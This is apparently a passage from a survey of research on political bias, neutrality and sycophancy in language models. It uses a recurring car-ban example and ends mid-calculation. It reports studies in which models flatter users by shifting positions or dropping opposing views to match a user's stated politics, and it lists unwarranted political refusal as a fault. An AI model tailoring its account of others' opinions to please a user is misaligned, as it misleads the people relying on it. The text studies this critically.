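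### Looking for particular kinds of slant

OpenAI started from the ways in which an answer can go wrong. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five:

- user invalidation, which means dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting her words in scare quotes;
- user escalation, which means repeating her political stance in stronger terms;
- personal political expression, which means presenting an opinion as the model's own;
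- asymmetric coverage, which means emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side;
- political refusal, which means declining to answer a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI's test for political bias has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On the US border, the neutral version is a question about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the most conservative version is a claim that the country is being invaded, followed by a question about why the military isn't involved. GPT-5 thinking graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Most of the bias appeared in answers to emotionally charged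 prompts, and strongly liberal prompts had a larger effect than strongly conservative ones. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate objectivity, and these scored above zero too.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, for example, up to one political answer in 100 could be biased.

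In both tests the company chose the standard, wrote the prompts and had its own model grade the answers. A grader may share the blind spots of the model it grades. If both have learned only a weak version of the shopkeepers' case against the car ban, the grader won't mark an answer down for giving that version. Anthropic also tried other graders, and GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The scores therefore depend little on which company's model does the grading, but agreement among models doesn't show that people on both sides would find the answers fair. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with human graders.

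### Equal approval from both sides

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed letting the people who disagree judge whether an answer is neutral. Under this definition, an answer is neutral if the percentage of people who would say it fairly includes their perspective is the same on each side and as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

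Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned the idea into a formula and tested it on a large scale. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the approval that the answer receives from each side. Some answers are clearly inferior, because another answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}(x)$, and the most neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

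$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \bigl|\,s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose residents rate four answers about the car ban, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Supporters of the ban | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the ban | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Argues against the ban | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Gives one paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Declines to answer | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer the two-paragraph answer, so the refusal isn't on the frontier. Among the other three, the two-paragraph answer has by far the smallest gap, at 0.02. Without the frontier condition, a model could count as neutral by giving answers that both sides dislike equally.

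The researchers chose 20 American policy disputes, including abortion, gun control and a carbon tax, and for each took ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, based on Reddit posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each answered every question in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote three other answers to each question: one for each side, and a balanced one made by shortening those two into paragraphs of equal length and adding a brief opening and closing. That made 1,600 answers of about 150 words each.

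The study had 7,434 American participants. Each stated a position on four of the issues, read one answer on each issue without knowing its source, and rated each answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. Strong disagreement counts as 0, a neutral response as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1, so a score of 0.68 is an average rating and doesn't mean that 68% of people approved.

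| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it was the most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

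The two sides approved of the balanced answer almost equally, and each side's approval was only 0.06 lower than for an answer written entirely for that side. Four of the five default answers were more popular with liberals, and GPT's had the largest gap. Grok's default answer was nearly as even as the balanced answer but less popular with both sides, and it reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. Vivek (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* that other audits have also found that chatbots differ in partisan slant.

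The overall lean varied a lot from issue to issue. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the defaults did better with the conservative side. Most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, and their opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the usual left–right division. This is a good reason to define the sides separately for each issue, which the two companies' tests don't do. Defining them separately also makes the method usable outside the United States.

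Balanced answers lost much more approval on some disputes than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one written for their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people objecting that the answer included the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

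The researchers also had a model sort the comments of people who strongly disliked an answer. Among those who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 10% complained of false balance, compared with 6% for default answers. But few people strongly disliked the balanced answers, so the complaint came up in only about one in 250 ratings of them, about as often as for the defaults. Of the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45% called it one-sided, even though each side had a paragraph of the same length. Psychologists have long observed that committed partisans see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, and call this the hostile media effect.

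### What approval can't certify

The seven ratings were positively correlated, so people who approved of an answer also tended to say it was fair, it summarised the issue well and they could trust the model behind it. Stray and colleagues conclude that the questions measure one thing, which they call "ideologically-motivated approval". The fairness ratings support this, since participants on average rated an answer that argued only for their own side at least as fair as the balanced one.

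A high rating for fairness or summary quality is therefore not independent evidence that an answer is fair or that its summary is correct. The study also excluded factual disputes, and its scores don't depend on whether the claims in the answers were true. An answer about the car ban could cite rising shop sales in a town called Eastmere without losing approval, because neither side would know that the town was invented.

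Stray and colleagues expect the method to encourage accuracy anyway. Supporters and opponents of a ban would each object to misleading arguments for the other side, so misleading answers should lose approval. They point out that a similar contest between partisans has improved crowd-sourced fact-checking. This is plausible for errors that one side can recognise, but the researchers leave the question for future work. Partisans can also object to true statements. If an answer correctly states that the council has exempted ambulances, opponents who believe otherwise may mark it down.

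The study's idea of balance also assumes two sides. An answer with one paragraph for the ban and one against it could win equal approval from both sides while omitting residents who want a fee for drivers or better buses first. OvertonScore, which counts how many groups feel represented, would detect that omission. Still, the result is useful to anyone who asks a model about a contested policy, because asking for one paragraph from each side, of equal length, produced a more evenly liked answer than any of the models gave by default.

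### Influence that resembles deliberation

A balanced answer can still change people's minds, and sometimes it should, as long as they change them for good reasons. Stray argues that a model trained to have no effect on voting intentions would be a bad one, because it would have to hide or dispute any fact that might change a user's mind.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares a model's influence on people's opinions with the results of deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The changes in opinion show roughly where informed discussion leads people. If conversations with a model move people in the same directions, that is some evidence that the model's influence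 is legitimate. This test doesn't require people to agree beforehand on which direction is right.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects including taxes, energy, elections and the design of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

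Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The link was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), but absent among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects.

But conversations with models didn't bring people closer together, as the deliberative polls had. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 10. After the conversations, it grew by 0.03, which is effectively no change. The overall spread of opinions shrank by 0.13 in the polls and grew by about 0.1 after the conversations, although the growth wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more sycophantic than fellow citizens with opposing views, but they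 didn't test this.

DeliberationBench measures the effect of a conversation, not the balance of what the model wrote. If a deliberative poll had moved residents towards the car ban, a model that argued only for the ban could match that shift perfectly. The standard also reflects any slant in the poll's briefing materials, goes out of date as circumstances change, and could penalise a model for giving users better information than the poll did. For these reasons, the researchers advise against training models to match the polls. Their method works better as a warning system, in which a large difference from the poll prompts someone to check what the model told people.

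### False balance on settled questions

The evidence has settled whether the climate is warming, so giving each side a paragraph would be false balance. Whether the government should tax carbon emissions is partly a question of values, so an answer that gave only one side would be unbalanced. People who accept the same climate science can disagree about how much cost to impose on today's households for the sake of later generations, or about whether they trust a government to spend the money well.

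A good answer on the tax treats the warming as established and sets out the disagreement about the policy. As with the belief about ambulances, it can report that some opponents doubt the science if it also states what the evidence shows. How much a particular tax would cut emissions is also a factual question, but it is less settled, so the answer should give a range of estimates.

The standards of balance differ in how they handle the question of whether the planet is warming. OpenAI's test penalises uneven coverage only where there are several legitimate viewpoints, so the grader has to decide whether doubts about warming are legitimate. Anthropic's test rewards similarly strong evidence for each side, which would be the wrong goal for a pair of requests to argue that the planet is warming and that it isn't. Maximum equal approval could also select the worse answer. If a direct answer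 scores 0.90 with people who accept the science and 0.20 with people who doubt it, while an answer with two equal sides scores 0.60 with both groups, it would select the two-sided answer. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting PARETO to questions of value, and they argue that most real controversies involve values somewhere. The carbon tax does, but people also ask chatbots factual questions, such as whether vaccines are safe.

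A benchmark can reward false balance if it scores answers on the variety of views they cover without checking whether those views are true. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) scores models on how fully their answers cover a list of perspectives for each of 2,941 debatable questions. GPT-4 extracted the perspectives from web pages, and human annotators checked that the pages supported them. In the paper's example, the question is how crop circles form, and one listed perspective is that extraterrestrials left them as signs. An answer could therefore score higher by presenting the alien theory as one view among several. The researchers used only authoritative websites as sources, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because a page that debunks a theory also has to describe it.

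Models seem to avoid false balance fairly well on settled science. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The prompts ranged from neutral questions to ones from a strongly sceptical user. A grading model scored the answers for false balance from 0 to 3, and the scores stayed close to 0 however sceptical the user was. On climate change, Llama used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when the user was sceptical.

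The results on vaccines were less reassuring. When the user repeated a vaccine myth, Llama's rebuttal was slightly weaker if the user also sounded sceptical. The effect didn't appear in Qwen, and Cheon measured it by counting certain kinds of phrase, which is only a rough guide to what an answer conveys. These models are also much weaker than current chatbots. The study is still fairly good evidence that models don't routinely present settled science as a debate.

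False balance may be more common on moral questions with wide agreement. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions, which they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 69% of cases and avoided the question in another 17%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain. The developers have since replaced both models.

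The opposite fault, giving only one side, appears when users demand a short answer. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) told models to answer yes or no and explain why. The models gave balanced reasoning in at most 11% of answers, and usually in none, even on matters of opinion. The main exceptions were abortion and LGBT rights, where models tended to avoid a direct yes or no. Since the prompt asked for a yes or no, this doesn't show that the models couldn't produce the other side's arguments. It does suggest that some models treat a few famous controversies as needing two sides, but not other disputes about values.

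### Is political neutrality possible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be truly neutral. They give several reasons, which the car ban can illustrate:

- Every answer takes some position. A fee for drivers may look like neutral ground between a ban and open streets, but it is a policy that residents at both ends reject.
- Silence isn't neutral either. If the council is about to approve the ban, a chatbot that refuses to discuss it helps the side that is already winning.
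- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everybody shares.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind a system are hard to establish.
- Training text and human raters have slants of their own, and because a model samples its answers at random, one that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer on a particular occasion.

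Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The models didn't favour any one party and mostly ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, apart from Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. This is evidence against party bias outside the United States. But the first argument affects how to read the result, because the middle of Swedish politics is also a political position and differs from the middle of American politics.

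Neutrality can be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz wrote. Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways for developers to approximate it instead of giving up on it.

| Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no information |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | The user may be confused or frustrated |
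| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers are long, and weak views can look strong |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its slant | The slant can still influence the user |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Answers can't fit an individual's needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model adopts each user's own slant | Users hear less from the other side |
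| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's slants | Informed users can still be swayed |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different slants compete | Users face contradictory and sometimes unsafe answers |

For system transparency, they suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings on several dimensions and their likely sources, with separate labels for different countries. They also consider the objection that some limited forms of neutrality may be possible for anyone who accepts the values behind them. For instance, a council could justify its transport policy without claiming that cycling is a better way to live than driving.

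Stray and colleagues offer a different reply. They accept that an answer about values can't avoid taking some view, but argue that the purpose of neutrality in mediation is to keep the trust of both sides, and that a survey can measure whether an answer does so. This addresses the argument that there is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because both sides can approve equally of an answer without one. It also largely addresses the argument about verification, at least for the answers that people have rated.

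It is less successful against the argument about power, which is that treating both sides equally may help to keep things as they are when one side is much stronger. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group the same weight as a large one, that openly favouring one side would drive the other to a different source, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. Equal weight does help minorities, but only those that count as a side, and it would help a powerful minority just as much.

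The two papers disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. PARETO's balanced answer is a short version of what Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism, and both groups warn that somebody has to choose which views to include. Governments may want a part in that choice. A 2025 US executive order requires companies that supply AI to the federal government to keep it free of political bias, but Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* points out that the order's definition of bias favours the government's own position on contentious issues such as diversity programmes.

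Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which sides to include based on the distribution of public opinion. If an answer has room for $k$ sides, every like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population would be guaranteed a place. With six sides, the threshold is about 17%, so the 8% of residents who think a council should not tell people how to travel would have no such guarantee. Giving them one would take 13 sides, more than most people asking a chatbot about a car ban would want to read.

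## Does the balance hold when the wording or the user changes?

A fair answer to "Should a city ban cars from its centre?" is of limited use if it becomes one-sided when a resident asks for a shorter version, calls the ban a "road closure" or mentions that she owns a shop. Researchers who vary such details have found shifts large enough to change which side a model seems to favour. They have also shown that a tester's instructions can bias the answers, which makes some widely reported results hard to interpret.

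### What a 30-word limit did to a political audit

In June 2026, Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Mediaite covered the results under the headline *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Even Arya, which the social media platform Gab markets as conservative, did so in 50%.

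Schaul told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. Few people ask a chatbot political questions that way. A critic of the audit reran it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first with the same instructions and then removing one feature at a time.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Original audit | 80% | 43% |
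| Rerun, same instructions | about the same | 38% |
| Rerun, no word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Rerun, no system prompt at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| Rerun, no system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

In the last condition GPT-5.5 gave arguments for both sides in 81.1% of its answers, and Claude did so in all of them.

The word limit explains part of the fall, but removing the rest of the system prompt also made a large difference to GPT-5.5. The critic tried the instructions one by one and suspects the line "Do not give the essay a title", because essays usually argue for something and the word "essay" may have invited a one-sided answer. This is only a guess, since the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error. Short answers can still give both sides, as Gemini's did 93% of the time under the original limit. But a tight limit seems to make models choose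 what to leave out, and most of them left out the right-leaning argument.

Unlike the earlier steps, the final step in the table changed the questions. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, where the audit had counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer although most Republicans would say no. The percentages are consistent with a cut from 30 questions to 19. If so, about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's answers to the dropped questions had given only the left-leaning side, and dropping them lowered its score without any change in its other answers.

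Dropping the question about conquest seems right, because giving conquest equal space would be false balance. But the 30% rule is a choice, like the minimum support a resident's view needs to count in the car-ban example. A position held by a quarter of Republicans would fail the rule, and a reader might still want to know the reasons for it.

### Mentioning a side and weighing it fairly

The critic also applied a stricter test, checking whether each answer preferred one side or gave the other little serious consideration. On the remaining questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, although 81.1% included arguments from both sides. Claude showed at least some preference for the left in 29.5% of its answers, and all of those answers still gave the right-leaning view substantive consideration.

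An answer about the car ban could set out the shopkeepers' case in full, then conclude that "on balance, the health benefits make a ban worthwhile". An audit like Schaul's would count this answer as giving both sides, even though it decides against the shopkeepers. The audit's measure therefore missed this kind of slant, which remains even when answers are long enough to include every side's case.

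Some of the leftward preference may be defensible. The critic notes good evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, so an answer that reports it will look left-leaning while Republicans favour tariffs. Some questions were also loaded. One asked whether the government should decide which classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail?", and most conservatives would deny that they oppose academic freedom. To reduce this problem, the critic scored the overall leaning of each answer, including its evidence, framing and conclusions. By that measure, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 81.1% favoured neither side.

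Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, graded the answers. Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels for which side's arguments an answer contained, which strongly supports the table. Judging whether an answer prefers one side is harder, and the two graders come from the companies whose models they were grading. However, human ratings are consistent with the graders' results. Stray and colleagues showed models' default answers to Americans on both sides. GPT's answers had the largest gap in approval, with higher approval from liberals, and Claude's had a smaller gap. Newer models have since replaced both of the models in the rerun.

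### Loaded words and loaded questions

Users rarely write in a tester's neutral language. One person asks about "undocumented migrants" and another about "illegal immigrants", and the choice of term hints at their views. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models shift towards the position that a user's words suggest, which it calls "ideological mimicry".

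The researchers asked seven open-weight models and three closed ones about ten disputes, including abortion, gun control and climate policy. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a company runs a closed one on its own computers. The researchers recorded each answer as a position on a five-point scale. In some tests the model chose the position from a list. In others it wrote freely, and three of the ten models graded all the text, including their own. In one test, the researchers wrote each question twice, changing only the contested terms. In the dispute over banning cars, one version might use the term "traffic-free streets" and the other "road closures".

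On average, changing the terms moved a model's position 0.74 points towards the side associated with the new terms. In some pairs, the model switched sides.

| Models | Reversals, multiple choice | Reversals, written answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Written answers are closer to what people see in a chat, and in those the closed models reversed in only about one in 80 pairs. The open-weight models' rate is less certain, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model graded the answers. The closed models also differed greatly from each other on multiple-choice questions, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each reversed in fewer than 1%. Developers can evidently make a model much less sensitive to vocabulary.

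Assumptions built into a question shifted answers by an average of 1.14 points, more than single terms did. For example, a question about immigration might begin with pressure on public services or with migrants' contribution to the economy. Models are harder to fault for responding to these assumptions than to single terms. A resident who asks "Given how many shops will lose their deliveries, should the city ban cars?" has raised a real concern. A good answer would spend some time on it, but would also mention the exemption for delivery vans and the reasons other people favour the ban. The researchers scored the position each answer took, so their results don't show how many answers did both.

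Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that some of the shifts they record may come from the form of the question rather than its politics. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) tried to push models to the left or right before asking them 200 yes-or-no questions. Telling the models to play a left-wing or right-wing political consultant had little effect on most of them. Showing them four political questions already answered from one side had a much larger effect, particularly on economic questions and in larger, newer models. But when the researchers reversed the test questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted in unexpected ways.

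### When the model knows the user's politics

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also kept the question fixed and added a short biography of the user. The 2,700 profiles varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Ideology had by far the largest effect. Every model they could analyse moved towards the liberal side for a liberal user and the conservative side for a conservative one. The gap between the two was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and between 0.83 and 1.48 for the open-weight models. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. This is reassuring, because inferring people's politics from their race would be stereotyping.

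Users can reveal their politics by describing themselves or by giving an opinion, and models may react differently to each. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two effects. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items containing evidence for both sides, such as a report that stricter air-quality rules had raised investment in renewable energy by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. Some prompts added a profile of a political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", others added a first-person opinion with no clues about who held it, and some added both.

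Models that shifted a lot in response to opinions did not necessarily shift a lot in response to profiles, or vice versa. When a prompt included both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. The researchers also gave five of the models political personas to see if this would make them shift less. The personas changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far a user could shift them, so a business can't expect to fix sycophancy by telling its chatbot to be a centrist.

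The direction of the pull varies across experiments. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) summarises work by Törnberg and Schimmel, who found that models accommodate conservative users more than liberal ones. This could be because models that start on the left have further to move. But in the wording tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, terms and premises moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline when they came from the side that liberal users pulled answers towards, and 0.23 points when they came from the other side.

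Most of these tests use a single message, which may understate the problem. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) found that sustained argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. A shopkeeper who argues with a chatbot about the ban for ten minutes may end up with an account much closer to her own opinion than the chatbot's first answer was.

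### Which viewpoints disappear?

A shift on a five-point scale doesn't show how many viewpoints the answer still covers. A model could lean towards the shopkeeper and still describe all six positions, or it could drop four of them. The benchmark PLURALEVAL, from *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, measures this coverage directly.

Its list of viewpoints comes from about 1,200 discussions on the online forum Reddit, in communities devoted to economics, politics and personal disputes. A program first splits each comment into single opinions. For example, it would split the comment "I'd back the car ban if deliveries were exempt, but the buses are hopeless and nobody at the council listens" into three opinions: support with an exemption, a complaint about buses and a complaint about the council. The program then groups matching opinions from different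 comments and summarizes each group. Another model checks which summaries a chatbot's answers express, and these matches determine the answers' scores for coverage and validity.

This avoids one weakness of OvertonBench, which assigned each participant to a single group even if she held several opinions. It has weaknesses of its own:

- The model that checks for matches agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs. Most of its mistakes were too generous, such as accepting an opinion on the same subject that made a slightly different point.
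- It counts the viewpoints found across several answers to the same question, so a person who reads one answer will usually see fewer.
- Reddit's users are not typical of the public, and men are heavily over-represented. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints that its source makes visible.

When the researchers added a statement of the user's belief to the prompt, coverage fell, mainly because the answers dropped views that opposed the user's. The generous matching probably hides part of this loss, because a vague remark about the other side could still count as covering it. The loss is especially harmful for a resident trying to understand her opponents, because the missing views are the ones she is least likely to know, and she has no sign that they are missing.

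The researchers also asked models which of two opinions from a discussion had received more votes. On personal disputes, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, was right 77.4% of the time when the prompt was neutral and 71.2% when it included the user's belief. Guessing would give 50%. The drop is modest but hard to excuse, because the user's belief can't change how other people voted. A model that adjusts its answers to agree with the user becomes less accurate about public opinion.

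### Asking in another language

A resident who asks about the ban in Spanish may get a different answer than a neighbour who asks in English. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this, had 11 models write a total of roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against, then used it to measure where the neutral passages fell between them. If a model's neutral passages about a ban are closer to its passages in favour in Greek than in Korean, its neutral point differs between the two languages.

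The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic differences in the neutral point, the topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Switching languages would therefore change the slant more than switching to another company's chatbot. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer couldn't correct for the effect with a fixed adjustment for each language.

These percentages are shares of the systematic differences, which made up only 12% of all the variation, so language explained about 7% of the total. The other 88% was variation among passages the same model wrote on the same topic, in the same language, from differently worded prompts. Some of those prompts also asked for different kinds of text or different aspects of a topic, such as climate change mitigation. Even so, how a person asks appears to matter much more than the language they ask in, and one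 answer is a poor guide to a model's usual position.

The method is also fairly indirect. A neutral point can move because the neutral passages changed or because the model argued one side more strongly in that language. On single passages, the classifier's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between human raters. The agreement was better for averages over a topic. All the models received the same translated phrases, so part of the effect could come from the translations.

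A smaller study, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. This questionnaire uses 62 statements to place people on an economic and a social scale. On the economic scale, where lower numbers are further left, GPT-3.5 moved right, from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French. The much newer GPT-5.2 moved left, from −5.7 to −7.4, and Qwen-2.5 hardly moved. To check the translations, the researchers also used a new machine translation, and 12 of the 13 shifts that didn't depend on a few particular questions remained.

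All five models stayed on the economic left in every language, but between four and five of the ten possible pairs swapped places when the language changed from English. Some of those pairs had scored nearly the same in English. A claim that one chatbot is further left than another may hold only in the language of the test.

The two studies' findings differ on whether models' results change across languages in the same way. Amayuelas and colleagues could partly predict one model's pattern across languages from the average of the other ten, with a correlation of 0.61, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues found no common direction. One study measured written passages and the other questionnaire choices, which may be enough to explain the difference. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used statements from websites that help voters choose a party and found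 almost no difference across five western European languages. Language can clearly affect the result, but how much depends on the languages and the test.

Some variation by language could be useful, since someone who asks about healthcare in Swedish probably wants to know about the Swedish debate. If models were adapting in this way, differences between their neutral points in each language should match differences in cultural values between the places where people speak those languages. Amayuelas and colleagues tested for this and found no match beyond chance.

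### Helpful adaptation and sycophancy

A chatbot should take some account of what a user says about herself. If the resident uses a wheelchair, an answer about the car ban should explain early on who would be exempt. If she is twelve, it should use simpler words. But it can be difficult to tell changes like these from sycophancy. This is particularly hard when a user's message contains new evidence, as *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) points out, because a model should change its answer when the evidence changes.

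Probability theory gives a standard for factual claims. Let $F$ be the claim that shop takings would fall under a ban, and $E$ be what the user has said. Bayes' rule gives the odds of $F$ after hearing $E$:

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(\text{not } F \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid \text{not } F)}$$

Suppose a model starts with a 40% probability that takings would fall, or odds of 2 to 3. The shopkeeper then reports that hers fell when roadworks closed the street last spring. If that report is twice as likely in a city where a ban would hurt trade as in one where it wouldn't, the odds double to 4 to 3 and the probability rises to 57%. Now suppose she says only that she hates the idea of a ban. If shopkeepers are about as likely to say so whether or not a ban would hurt trade, the odds should barely change. The probability should stay at about 40%, and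 a model that moves to 57% is being sycophantic.

Bayes' rule doesn't settle what to do about the user's values, so it helps to consider what she wants from the answer. If she asks "What should I tell the council, given that my shop depends on vans?", the model should use her priorities because she has asked for advice, but they are irrelevant if she asks what people in the city think. Most of the shifts described above are harder to defend by this standard, because the users in those tests mentioned their politics without asking for an answer that suited people like them.

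Personal disputes allow a neater test. Suppose a cyclist and a delivery driver quarrel over a blocked lane, and each asks a chatbot who was at fault. A model that tells both that they did nothing wrong is probably flattering at least one. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test in which both parties narrate the same dispute. The test also counts the opposite error, blaming whichever party is asking, because a developer could otherwise reduce flattery by training a model to criticise everyone. In the experiments, a model trained with a new method had the lowest rate of flattery among those compared, with a similar rate of excessive criticism on the paired disputes.

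A resident can run much the same check on the car ban. She can ask what people think of it, first saying she is a shopkeeper and then, in a separate conversation, that she is a cyclist, with the chatbot's memory switched off. She should ask each version a few times, because answers vary anyway. The order, examples and tone may reasonably differ. But if the answers for the cyclist leave out the timber merchant who needs a van, or those for the shopkeeper claim that most residents oppose the ban, the user's identity has changed the model's account of other people's opinions.

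## Do more perspectives make a model's own answer more accurate?

Asking a model the same question in several ways can show that its answer is unstable, and might also produce a more accurate one. A resident who wants to know whether a car ban would push traffic into nearby streets could ask ten times and take the most common reply. She could also ask the model to answer as a traffic engineer, or have several models argue about it. On questions with known answers, some of these methods raise accuracy, but most of the gain seems to come from making more attempts rather than from varying the perspective.

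### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose five judges each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

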